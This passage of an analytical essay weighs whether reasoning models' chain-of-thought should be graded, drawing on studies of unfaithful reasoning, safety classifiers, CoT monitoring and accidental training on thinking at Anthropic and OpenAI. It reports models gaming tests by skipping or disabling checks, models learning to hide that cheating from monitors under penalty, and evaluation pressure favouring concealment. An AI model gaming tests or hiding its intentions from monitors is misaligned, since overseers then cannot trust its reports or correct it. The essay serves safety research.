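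Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 such pairs. Under their fairly strict criteria, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of them, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget on 0.04%. They acknowledge that changing the wording might instead change which facts a model recalls, although in some pairs the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. R1's rate is so low that this test gives little reason to dismiss its thinking in general, but the test detects only influences strong enough to make a model contradict itself.

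#### Thinking that continues after the answer has settled

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine open-weight models with the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's internal activity into probabilities for the next token. They used it to estimate how strongly the model already favoured the correct answer at each step of its thinking. They treated the model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 30%, then checked whether the written thinking had reached the answer yet. On average, the internal commitment and the written thinking matched at only 61.9% of steps.

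The detectors recorded 168,302 mismatches, and 58.0% of them were what Li and colleagues call confabulated steps, where the model kept writing plausible reasoning after its internal estimate had stopped changing. The figure counts detections rather than separate steps, because one step can fall into several categories. A stable estimate doesn't prove the text was useless, so Li and colleagues ran three more tests.

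- They cut the thinking off at a confabulated step and had the model answer from what remained. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step in the same output. However, a random cut may come earlier and remove more of the useful thinking. Compared with cuts two steps away, the gain works out at about 2.8 points.
- They left the thinking at full length but replaced the text of one step with text from another output. Doing this at a confabulated step changed accuracy by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Doing it at other steps lowered accuracy by about 2 points.
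- They removed the part of the model's internal activity that pointed towards the correct answer. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, this changed whether the answer was right in up to 55% of cases on a planning task. The internal signal therefore seems to affect the answer and not merely accompany it.

The first two tests bear most directly on grading. If the model would give the same answer without a step, or with nonsense in its place, then grading that step does not grade how the model got its answer. But the results depend heavily on the task. Cutting at a confabulated step rather than a nearby one helped mainly on logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions with simple answers. The benefit disappeared on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, where the model may still have been working out the answer. On a test of formal logic, replacing the text of a confabulated step lowered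 accuracy by 8.8 points.

Written reasoning can also help a model without accurately showing when the model arrived at its answer. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, reasoning tended to improve accuracy most where the text matched the internal estimate least. The correlation was −0.42, though one planning benchmark accounts for much of it. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

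#### Opposite answers with similar reasoning

In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) compared the reasoning behind opposite answers to the same question. Eight models answered 200 factual questions after seeing a document with a false answer. In one version, the model first answered by itself and then saw the document. In another, Jeripity Venkata told the model in the prompt to rely on its own knowledge and warned it that the document might contain errors.

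In 71 cases, a model accepted the false answer in one version and rejected it in the other. If the reasoning drove the decision, it should have differed between the two. Yet the reasoning was nearly as similar in these pairs as in pairs with the same answer, averaging 0.784 and 0.817 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.140 for unrelated questions. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described Tsutomu Seki both times as a Japanese astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it partly accepted the document's claim that he was a politician in one version and rejected it in the other.

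As Jeripity Venkata says, this is a correlation and doesn't test causation. It is also weaker than the 96% suggests. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" to keep differences in the prompts from distorting the result. But the models were choosing between a document and their own knowledge, so those phrases may have contained much of the stated reason for the choice. Two people could agree on every fact about Seki and still disagree about whether to trust the document.

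There were exceptions. GPT-4o's reasoning changed measurably when its answer did. For the three reasoning models, the thinking differed more between opposite answers than the explanations in the final replies did, though Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for most of that gap.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses counterfactual experiments to test explanations of models' behaviour. It describes cases in which the thinking gave no false reason for the model's action, but a reader still could not have predicted the action from it. A grader could give such thinking good marks for coherence and accuracy without learning what decided the outcome.

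### Judging the reasoning as a proof

Supporters of grading the reasoning can reasonably reply that a grader can judge a model's written reasoning whatever caused the answer, just as a mathematician can referee a proof without knowing how its author found it. The author may have guessed the theorem and written the proof a year later. The theorem is still true if each step follows from the ones before, and a proof with a faulty step needs repair even if the theorem is true.

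Consider a problem from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. It asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. The answer is n = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, gave that answer in one of the examples that Arcuschin and colleagues collected. For n = 1, it offered a = 3, b = 3 and c = 2, which doesn't work, because the left side is 15 and the right side is 8. For n = 2, it tried one set of numbers, found that they failed, and announced that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards.

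A grader can fail this argument without testing what caused the model's answer, because one unsuccessful attempt can't rule out infinitely many possibilities. When Arcuschin and colleagues showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it also judged the deduction invalid. They found fewer of these leaps in reasoning models than in comparable non-reasoning models, but they expect the leaps to persist because training that rewards only the final result doesn't reward making each step sound.

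Software can do some of this checking. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found 12 prompts that together enabled OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to detect all but 3 of 140 reasoning errors. Model graders also make mistakes, but people can at least examine and settle a disputed step in a proof.

Grading the reasoning measures whether a model can produce an argument that holds up, which is particularly useful if the user wants the argument as well as the result. A good grade is also harder to get by luck, since a model is very unlikely to guess a whole valid proof. It could still have memorised one, so this kind of test needs new problems too.

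The comparison with proofs works less well outside mathematics. A valid proof establishes its conclusion regardless of the author's motives, but most everyday reasoning only makes a conclusion more or less likely. Suppose a model advises a bank to refuse a loan and cites the applicant's irregular income, when what really changed its advice was the applicant's name. The written reasons might be sensible, and a grader could give them full marks, but they would leave out the influence of the name, which the bank most needed to know about. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for discounting bad outputs than for certifying good ones. That seems right for cases like this, because a good argument doesn't rule out a bad influence.

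Graders should also be able to apply the standard. In a trial by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators rated the coherence of physics solutions, and 92% of their ratings were the same. The researchers dropped the coherence question because it gave them almost no information, and kept the question of where the first false step was. FRS has a related weakness, because its marks for faithfulness, coherence and utility are so closely correlated (0.90 or more) that together they provide little more information than a single mark.

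### Proofs in the answer and thinking before it

A proof in the final answer is different from the thinking that comes before it. If a user asks for a proof, the proof is the answer, and a grader who checks every line of it is still grading only the final answer. In the earlier notation, the grader computes g(x, y) with a demanding standard for y. This is compatible with leaving the thinking out of the score.

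The two studies that counted faulty or evasive solutions behind right answers, one by Yeadon and colleagues and one by Ren and colleagues, both judged the solutions that models gave in their replies rather than their thinking. Yeadon and colleagues asked for numbered steps in the reply, so they could test three models whose developers don't publish the weights. Both studies are good evidence that a model can give a correct number with a poor argument, but they don't show that an evaluator has to read the thinking to detect this.

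Standards for proofs suit thinking badly, because thinking includes the search for an argument as well as the argument itself. Even in finished solutions, Yeadon and colleagues did not count trying an approach and dropping it as an error, though they did count a false claim made along the way. Their annotators disagreed most about exploration, and thinking contains far more of it than a finished solution does.

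An evaluator who wants to grade reasoning can therefore often ask for it in the answer. The prompt in the carpet example could add "Show how you worked this out," and the grader could mark the explanation. This gives every model the same task, including those whose thinking is hidden, and lets the model choose which steps to include. But a model could add up the sides in its thinking and then write "6 × 3 = 18" in its reply. The explanation would deserve full marks, and only the thinking would show that the model had first used a method that gives the wrong area for most floors.

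## The case for reading the thinking without scoring it

The thinking in the carpet example is worth reading even if nobody grades it, because it shows a mistake that isn't visible in the answer. Some researchers think evaluators should treat the thinking as valuable evidence about a model but not grade it. They argue that such grades are unreliable, and that if they are used in training, the model learns to write thinking that scores well.

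*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, recommends more work on monitoring, or reading a model's thinking for signs that it intends to misbehave. The researchers call the method promising but imperfect, since some misbehaviour will go undetected.

### What a monitor can find

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). OpenAI was training a reasoning model of the same class as o1 on programming tasks that required passing a set of automated tests. The model sometimes cheated, for example by making the software skip the tests, and it often wrote openly about this in its thinking, with phrases such as "Let's hack". OpenAI had GPT-4o monitor both the thinking and the actions, which caught far more cheating than monitoring the actions alone.

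During the same training, the model discovered two tricks that worked in nearly all the practice tasks. OpenAI's staff noticed each one and fixed the bugs that allowed it. The cheating rate fell, and they didn't need to grade the thinking.

A monitor also gives verdicts, so the line between reading and scoring can look thin. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) makes it clearer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict facts about a model's behaviour, and OpenAI built 13 evaluations of it, of three kinds:

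- Researchers plant something in the prompt, such as a hint, and the monitor has to detect that it changed the model's behaviour.
- Experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used.
- Researchers have an independent way to tell whether the model cheated, and the monitor has to predict the result.

A model that writes "Let's hack" and then cheats does well here, because the monitor correctly predicts the cheating. Whether the thinking is polite, tidy or correct doesn't affect the score. In almost every setting, monitors that read the thinking did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor. The results were much worse on one test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

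This evidence may be getting weaker. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's thinking is less likely to contain incriminating information than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### How well classifiers judge thinking

A harmlessness grade often comes from a safety classifier such as Llama-Guard. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 classifiers on prompts, thinking and final answers. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines two quantities:

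- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe.
- Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. If it flags only one in a hundred of the texts it should flag, its F1 is close to zero, even if every flag is correct and its precision is therefore 100%.

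F1 also depends on the share of material that is unsafe, so the raw scores are hard to interpret. A useless classifier that flags everything has 100% recall, and its precision equals the unsafe share. The last column below gives the F1 it would get.

| Text judged | Average F1 of 18 classifiers | Best F1 | Unsafe share | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 75.8% | 91.2% | 57% | 72.6% |
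| Thinking | 66.3% | 84.3% | 46% | 63.0% |
| Final answers | 70.5% | 86.1% | 45% | 62.1% |

Fourteen of the 18 classifiers did best on prompts, next best on answers and worst on thinking. Although the average gap between answers and thinking is only 4.2 points, the average classifier beat the useless classifier by more than 8 points on answers and by only about 3 on thinking. At least six of the 18 did worse than the useless one on thinking.

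The labels treated as correct in this test are uncertain. Three language models supplied most of them by majority vote, and people stepped in only when none of the models on the winning side could quote the text that justified its verdict. Some of the classifiers' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels.

Even YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best classifier on thinking, would give a misleading score if unsafe thinking were rare. It missed 13.65% of the unsafe passages and wrongly flagged 15.77% of the safe ones. If 100 of 10,000 passages were unsafe, it would catch about 86 of them and wrongly flag about 1,561 safe ones. An evaluator would then report that 16.5% of the thinking is unsafe, when the true figure is 1%. The false-flag rate would probably be lower on everyday conversations, which contain fewer borderline passages, but even a false-flag rate of 1% would produce more false flags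 than correct ones. Someone who reads the flagged passages can discard the false alarms that an automatic score would include.

In *Reasoning Shield*, Li and colleagues found larger gaps. They had three experts label 800 answers and 800 passages of thinking from four commercial models, about half of them unsafe. All six moderation tools they tested did worse on thinking than on answers. The first version of Llama-Guard had the largest gap, on outputs from Grok-3, with an F1 of 42.1% on answers and 6.9% on thinking. With about half the passages unsafe, an F1 of 6.9% means that the tool caught no more than about 7% of the unsafe thinking. Li and colleagues think these tools often overlook harmful steps in the middle of the thinking when the conclusion is safe.

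Better tools can close much of the gap. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on 7,000 passages of thinking. Its F1 was 91.8% on thinking from open-weight models and 81.4% on thinking from commercial models, which its training data did not include. More detailed instructions raised GPT-4o's F1 on the open-weight models' thinking from 76.0% to 87.8%, but lowered Gemma 3's from 81.6% to 73.7%. The 18 classifiers in *TRACE* did not include the one Li and colleagues trained. The case against scoring thinking for harm therefore rests partly on the limits of current tools, and it will weaken if they improve.

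### The same thinking under three classifiers

Better tools won't help if evaluators disagree about what they are measuring. *Lie to Me* reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged planted hints 74.8% of the time. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), got the same figure with one classifier, but 91.6% and 94.8% with two others on the same outputs.

Young ran three classifiers on 10,276 outputs in which a hint had changed a model's answer. The first searched the thinking for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then passed any output without a match to three language models, which voted. The third asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The table gives the share of outputs that each classifier counted as acknowledging the hint, for four of the 12 models and for all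 12 combined.

| Model | Text patterns | Patterns and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the second classifier and seventh by Claude, and its two figures differ by 30.6 points. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third.

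Most of the disagreement is over what counts as acknowledging a hint. Suppose the thinking in the train example says, "The brother thinks it's 2 hours 35 minutes. Let me check," and then reaches 2 hours 35 minutes through a subtraction error. A text search finds the word "brother" and counts the hint as acknowledged. A stricter judge may decide that the thinking never presents his guess as a reason for the answer. Disagreement was greatest for hints that, like this one, gave someone's opinion. Of 2,034 outputs with such hints, the second classifier accepted 883 that Claude rejected and rejected only 2 that Claude accepted.

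Young doesn't claim that any one classifier is correct, and recommends reporting the range of results from several. Scoring choices can also change how models rank on their final answers, as Jo and colleagues found with extraction rules. But readers can usually agree on which answer an output gave. They have no equally simple way to settle whether mentioning the brother's guess counts as relying on it.

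Visible thinking can also mislead a grader. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that changing only an AI agent's reasoning can make model judges accept its failed runs.

### What happens when the grade becomes a reward

Suppose a developer gives a model 1 point for passing a set of tests and subtracts 1 point if a monitor finds talk of cheating in the thinking:

- Solving the problem honestly earns 1.
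- Failing honestly earns 0.
- Cheating and writing about it earns 0.
- Cheating without writing about it earns 1.

If the model can't solve the problem, cheating silently is the only option that earns any reward, so training will reinforce it whenever the model tries it.

OpenAI ran an experiment of this kind, giving a model a lower reward whenever its thinking triggered the monitor. The model cheated less and completed more tasks honestly than one trained without the penalty. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. In one example, the thinking begins "Nothing problematic here" and considers several possible bugs. The model then replaces the failing check with a line that does nothing.

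The monitor in this experiment read only the thinking. It might well have noticed the missing check if it had also seen the code, and OpenAI says this kind of cheating was possible only because the monitor couldn't see the model's actions. The experiment therefore shows that the thinking had stopped being useful evidence of the cheating, not that the cheating had become impossible to catch.

OpenAI concluded that developers should not put strong pressure on the thinking of advanced reasoning models. It later compared unpunished thinking to a person's private thoughts, because training gives the model no incentive to disguise it. Training for correct answers also favours thinking that helps reach them, so the visible text should contain some of the reasoning that leads to the answer.

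### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Following this advice is hard because a large training run combines many kinds of practice task with many graders, and the developer has to keep the thinking out of every grader's input. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had failed to do so.

Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's thinking in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes, or practice attempts. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the code included preference models, which score outputs by how much people would like them. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

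Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but it considers some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down plausible. The company already had little confidence that any leading model describes its reasoning fully and accurately, so its safety case doesn't depend on the thinking being complete. It relies on the weaker claim that the model probably isn't doing long, step-by-step reasoning about anything the thinking leaves out, since that kind of reasoning has to pass through the text.

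This was not the first such error. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier one that exposed Opus 4.6's thinking in less than 0.01% of samples, near the end of training. Redwood, an AI safety research group, argues that a check of 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger error. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of inputs contain thinking, the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one of them is

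1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

The chance is only about 1% for an error that affects 0.01% of inputs. Redwood suggests another test that developers can automate, in which they change only the thinking in an output and check whether the reward changes.

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' thinking out of training. OpenAI then used a new automated system to detect such exposure and found that graders had seen the thinking during part of the training of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

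OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to outside reviewers, who published their assessment as Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The review describes three kinds of evidence that the damage was small:

- OpenAI compared graders that could see the thinking with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that could not see it but had slightly different instructions.
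- The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. It did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking's.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded thinking and looked for changes in it. Various amounts of training failed to change the properties it studied, such as how confident the thinking sounded. All but one of these experiments involved more graded samples than any of the released models.

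Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. It estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. Its main reservation was that the tests could miss a rare but important change. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so the comparison could not rule out an effect on 1% of grades.

Redwood illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case. Suppose that in 0.1% of the graded attempts, the model's thinking mentions that it wants power, and the grader marks down only those attempts. The model might learn to stop mentioning this goal while the rest of its thinking stays the same, in which case its monitorability score would not move. The share of all attempts involved would be tiny:

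0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

That is 15 in every million. Redwood's figure is ten times higher because of a multiplication error. Redwood argues that OpenAI's training may be so large that even this fraction exceeds the training in almost all published research on the question. The corrected figure weakens that argument a little but doesn't settle it, because OpenAI treats the scale of its training as a commercial secret. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought the hypothetical case was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

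Redwood Research estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had suppressed such mentions. Even if it had, Redwood thought the model's thinking would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. The greater loss would be evidence about the model's goals, including evidence that might have changed how OpenAI trained later models.

Much of the reassurance also depends on trusting OpenAI. The company added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, and Redwood found OpenAI's analysis reasonable, assuming the missing details are favourable. Redwood called the case "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects OpenAI of selecting favourable evidence.

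### Evaluation scores as indirect pressure

Grading a model's thinking can shape models even if the grade is never used as a reward in training. Suppose a developer has two versions of a model, and each cheats on 4% of tasks. Version A mentions the cheating in its thinking every time, and version B mentions it one time in four. A monitor flags 4% of A's thinking and 1% of B's. If the developer releases B because it has fewer flags, it has picked the version that hides more of its cheating. If it then trains the next model on B's outputs, that model may learn to hide cheating too.

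Anthropic describes this danger in its report on Mythos Preview. If a developer keeps adjusting its training and checking the results against the same evaluation, the model can improve on that evaluation without improving elsewhere, much as if it had been trained on the evaluation directly. Anthropic calls this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In an example from Redwood Research, developers who reject model versions they catch cheating may end up with models whose cheating is harder to notice.

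Choosing between versions of a model puts much less pressure on it than reinforcement learning does. Choosing one of ten versions passes at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information from the evaluation to the model, whereas a training run supplies a reward for every attempt. One choice between finished models is unlikely to produce elaborate concealment. The risk grows if the developer makes hundreds of such choices, or if one version already conceals more than the others, as B does.

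There would be little point in reading the thinking and then ignoring it, even though that would avoid the problem. Anthropic tries to use what it finds while keeping its most important checks independent. It does not train or tune against its monitoring of training, its audits or its monitoring of models in use. When one of these reveals a problem, staff build a simple test that recreates it and adjust their fix until the model passes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. If the problem also fades in the original checks, the improvement is more likely to be real, because nobody tuned the fix to pass them. Anthropic acknowledges that these checks still influence training indirectly.

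An outside evaluator has less control. Once it publishes a benchmark that scores thinking, any developer can use it to choose between model versions, or train on similar prompts with a similar grader. Keeping the prompts private prevents direct training on them, but a developer that learns its scores can still choose the versions that score higher.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists indirect pressure among four threats to monitoring, but still recommends that developers use measures of monitorability in decisions about training and deployment. These positions are at least partly compatible. A good monitorability test would score version A higher, because a monitor could correctly predict all of its cheating. The developer would then be selecting for thinking that reveals the model's cheating, though only in situations that resemble the test.

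Training can put indirect pressure on a model's thinking even when nobody evaluates that thinking. A length limit encourages a model to write down less of its reasoning, and OpenAI notes that a model may also learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low-scoring answers. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability changed little overall. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that ordinary training on final answers has affected the thinking of Anthropic's models more than the accidents did, because the models don't sharply separate their thinking from their answers.

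### What answer-only rewards leave uncorrected

If the thinking is left out of the reward, bad thinking can go uncorrected or, as in R1's training, even earn a reward when the answer is right. Li and colleagues argue that rewards focused on the accuracy and safety of answers let risks build up unnoticed in the thinking. They also expect unsafe thinking to make unsafe answers more likely.

OpenAI's experiment partly supports this objection, because the penalised model cheated less and did more honest work. OpenAI accepts that light pressure on thinking can produce models that are more capable and better aligned. It still urges extreme caution, because a developer would struggle to tell when the model had started hiding its intentions. Part of the harm is that the measurements showing the benefit become less informative. A developer that relies on monitoring to catch misbehaviour therefore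 has more to lose than one that doesn't.

Answer-only rewards do correct some bad reasoning. If a model's training includes floors of many sizes, the model will usually get no reward for adding up the sides. The developer can also ask for the working as part of the answer and grade that.

Neither remedy helps with leak cases, because the refusal already gets full marks. DeepSeek dealt with this by grading R1's thinking for harmlessness, accepting some of the pressure that OpenAI warns against. With its gpt-oss models, OpenAI did not grade the thinking and relied on developers to filter it.

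## How often the thinking and the answer disagree

Which text is graded matters most when the thinking and the final answer would earn different grades. In leak and escape cases, for example, only one of the two is harmful. They can also disagree when neither is harmful.

If the thinking in the train example concludes "2 hours 25 minutes" but the final answer is 2 hours 35 minutes, the two contradict each other. Suppose instead that the thinking reads, "The brother says 2 hours 35 minutes, so I'll go with that," and the answer gives only the time. The conclusions match, but this is thinking-answer divergence because the answer leaves out an influence that appears in the thinking.

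A test for contradictions will usually miss divergence, and the reverse. Some apparent contradictions are also just extraction errors.

### Contradictions in models that answer questions about images

*CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looked for contradictions in four of Alibaba's small Qwen models, which have 2 to 7 billion parameters and handle both images and text. The researchers trained the models with rewards for right answers and correct format, much as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, then tested them on five benchmarks. CVBench has questions about objects in a picture, such as which of two is closer to the camera. MathVision and MathVista are maths tests, and PuzzleVQA and AlgoPuzzleVQA are visual puzzles.

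GPT-5 judged each output by writing down the thinking's conclusion, copying the final answer, and deciding whether the two meant the same thing. It was instructed to ignore whether either was correct. An output counted as inconsistent if the two differed in meaning or if the thinking reached no conclusion. The table gives the share of inconsistent outputs.

| Model | CVBench | MathVision | MathVista | PuzzleVQA | AlgoPuzzleVQA |
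|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 17.8% | 47.0% | 74.9% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.6% | 10.8% | 16.1% | 30.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.4% | 25.5% | 10.1% | 32.7% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1% | 15.8% | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.5% |

The smallest model's thinking never supported its answer on PuzzleVQA, yet 51.1% of its answers were right. Cao and colleagues suggest that the smaller models often write incomplete or empty thinking, which counts as inconsistent because it has no conclusion to compare with the answer. The smallest model therefore probably didn't contradict itself every time.

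The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on PuzzleVQA are more informative, because the researchers also report how often the answer was right:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 62.6% | 21.0% |
| Inconsistent | 12.9% | 3.6% |

Grading only the answers would give this model 62.6 + 12.9 = 75.5%. Grading the conclusion of its thinking would give at least 62.6%, from the consistent outputs with right answers. The grade would rise by another 3.6 points, to 66.2%, if the thinking was right every time an inconsistent answer was wrong. Even then, it would be at least 9 points lower than the answer-only grade.

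The answer was right in about 78% of the inconsistent outputs. Cao and colleagues found more generally that when the thinking and the answer disagreed, the answer was right more often than the thinking's conclusion, as one would expect from training that rewards only the answer. The disagreements lasted throughout training and often became more common.

The MathVision rates are less reliable. The paper reports 15.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its breakdown of the same model's results implies 60.7%. The difference may come from outputs with no usable conclusion or answer, which the paper's formula excludes but GPT-5 was instructed to count as inconsistent.

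### Rewarding consistency

Cao and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding a second reward during training, for consistency between the thinking and the answer. The reward was the probability that the thinking supports the answer, as estimated by a small classifier they trained on outputs labelled by GPT-5. The classifier matched GPT-5's labels 87% of the time on outputs it was not trained on.

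DeepSeek's method for R1-Zero added up an output's rewards, then compared the total with the average for its group. Cao and colleagues made the comparison separately for each reward:

A = α × (r_task − μ_task) / σ_task + β × (r_cons − μ_cons) / σ_cons

Here r_task is the reward for a right answer in the right format, and r_cons is the reward for consistency. Each μ is a group average, each σ is a standard deviation, and α and β set how much each reward counts. Training makes outputs with a high A more likely. Separating the two rewards matters late in training, when most outputs in a group may be equally right or wrong but still vary in consistency. If the rewards were simply added, consistency could then dominate.

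Inconsistency between the thinking and the answer fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and accuracy rose in 15. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on PuzzleVQA, inconsistency fell from 16.3% to 3.4%, but accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.6%. A grade based only on the answer would have barely changed, while a grade based on the thinking's conclusion would have risen by at least 7 points.

A model can become more consistent by giving the wrong answer that its thinking supports, so greater consistency is not always an improvement. When the researchers added the two rewards, inconsistency on PuzzleVQA fell to 0.6%, but accuracy also fell, to 75.3%. In training for CVBench, using GPT-4o-mini to judge consistency gave slightly less inconsistency than using their own classifier, but accuracy was 75.3% instead of 78.2%, and more of the outputs had a wrong answer that matched the thinking.

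The reward can also make the thinking agree with the answer without improving the reasoning. In one example, a model has to say whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera. Before the consistency training, its thinking notes that the cone looks smaller and concludes that the trailer is closer, but the model then gives the right answer, the cone. After the training, its thinking still notes that the cone looks smaller, but concludes from the cone's "size and position" that it is closer. The cone's position near the bottom of the picture supports this conclusion, but its small size counts against it. A consistency test would pass this output despite the faulty argument from size.

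This remedy also makes a grade for the thinking part of the reward, which OpenAI advises against for advanced models. It differs from punishing talk of cheating because a model can get a good grade by openly stating why it chose an answer. However, the model can also get a good grade by choosing an answer and then writing thinking to match.

### Contradictions across languages

In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) report how often the reasoning and answers of text-only models disagree in six languages. They gave six models multiple-choice questions on history, government and similar subjects from a multilingual version of MMLU. They then translated the outputs into English and removed the final answers. Another model, Llama-4-Scout, read the remaining reasoning and chose the option it supported, or marked it inconclusive. If this choice differed from the original answer,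 the output counted as inconsistent.

Only one of the six, Qwen3-32B with thinking turned on, was a reasoning model. Its results were:

| Language | Right answers | Inconsistent | Inconsistent when right | Inconsistent when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Spanish | 85.9% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| Ukrainian | 83.8% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 9.0% |
| Arabic | 81.5% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.3% |
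| Hindi | 81.1% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 11.6% |
| Korean | 81.1% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 18.0% |

With thinking turned off, the same model was inconsistent in 2.2% of its English outputs and 9.8% of its Korean ones.

Grading the reasoning instead of the answer would barely change the model's English score, because at least 87.6% of the English outputs had reasoning that supported the right answer. In Korean, a reasoning-only score would be between 76.0% and 79.4%. The model scores 7 points higher in English than in Korean when graded on answers, and would score 8 to 12 points higher if graded on reasoning.

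These rates depend heavily on Llama-4-Scout, which was not very accurate. Ovalle and colleagues checked 24 outputs and found that its choices matched people's 62.5% of the time. The 37.5% disagreement rate is much larger than any difference in the table. In one of the paper's examples, the reasoning rejects option A and supports option D, but Llama-4-Scout records A.

The Korean result also looks suspicious. When their answers were right, all six models were inconsistent much more often in Korean than in any other language. They might all reason worse in Korean, but the translation step could also have caused the difference. A Spanish speaker checked 30 of the translations from Spanish and found errors in two, which is little evidence about the Korean translations. The broader pattern holds without Korean, though. For Qwen3-32B with thinking on, inconsistency averaged 2.9% across Ukrainian,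 Arabic and Hindi, compared with 1.3% across English and Spanish.

### When a contradiction is a correction

Even a model whose answers rarely contradict its thinking may not follow that thinking to every conclusion. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) took completed thinking on GPQA questions, changed its conclusion to a different option, and had six open models answer from the altered text. The share of answers that matched the new conclusion ranged from 19.5% for QwQ-32B to 46.4% for a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1.

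The R1 imitator followed the new conclusion 24% of the time when it was simply asserted, and 54% of the time when GPT-4o-mini had written a plausible justification for it. These results show that an answer can depart from the thinking for a good reason, since an unsupported conclusion at the end of a sound argument is probably a mistake. They don't measure how often models contradict their own thinking in normal use.

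*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly reports that models sometimes gave the right answer after researchers had corrupted their thinking, even when the prompt told them to refer back to it. Grading only the answer would give credit for that recovery, while grading only the thinking would mark the output wrong. Grading for consistency between the two would also penalise the output, although the user got a better answer than the thinking supported.

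### Hints that appear in the thinking but not in the answer

The largest study of thinking-answer divergence comes from Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*. It uses the same kind of planted hint as *Lie to Me*. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, each with six different misleading hints:

- A professor favours a particular option.
- The model supposedly chose that option earlier.
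- A visual pattern points to it.
- Metadata attached to the question identifies it.
- The grading key expects it.
- Someone obtained the answer through unauthorised access to an answer key.

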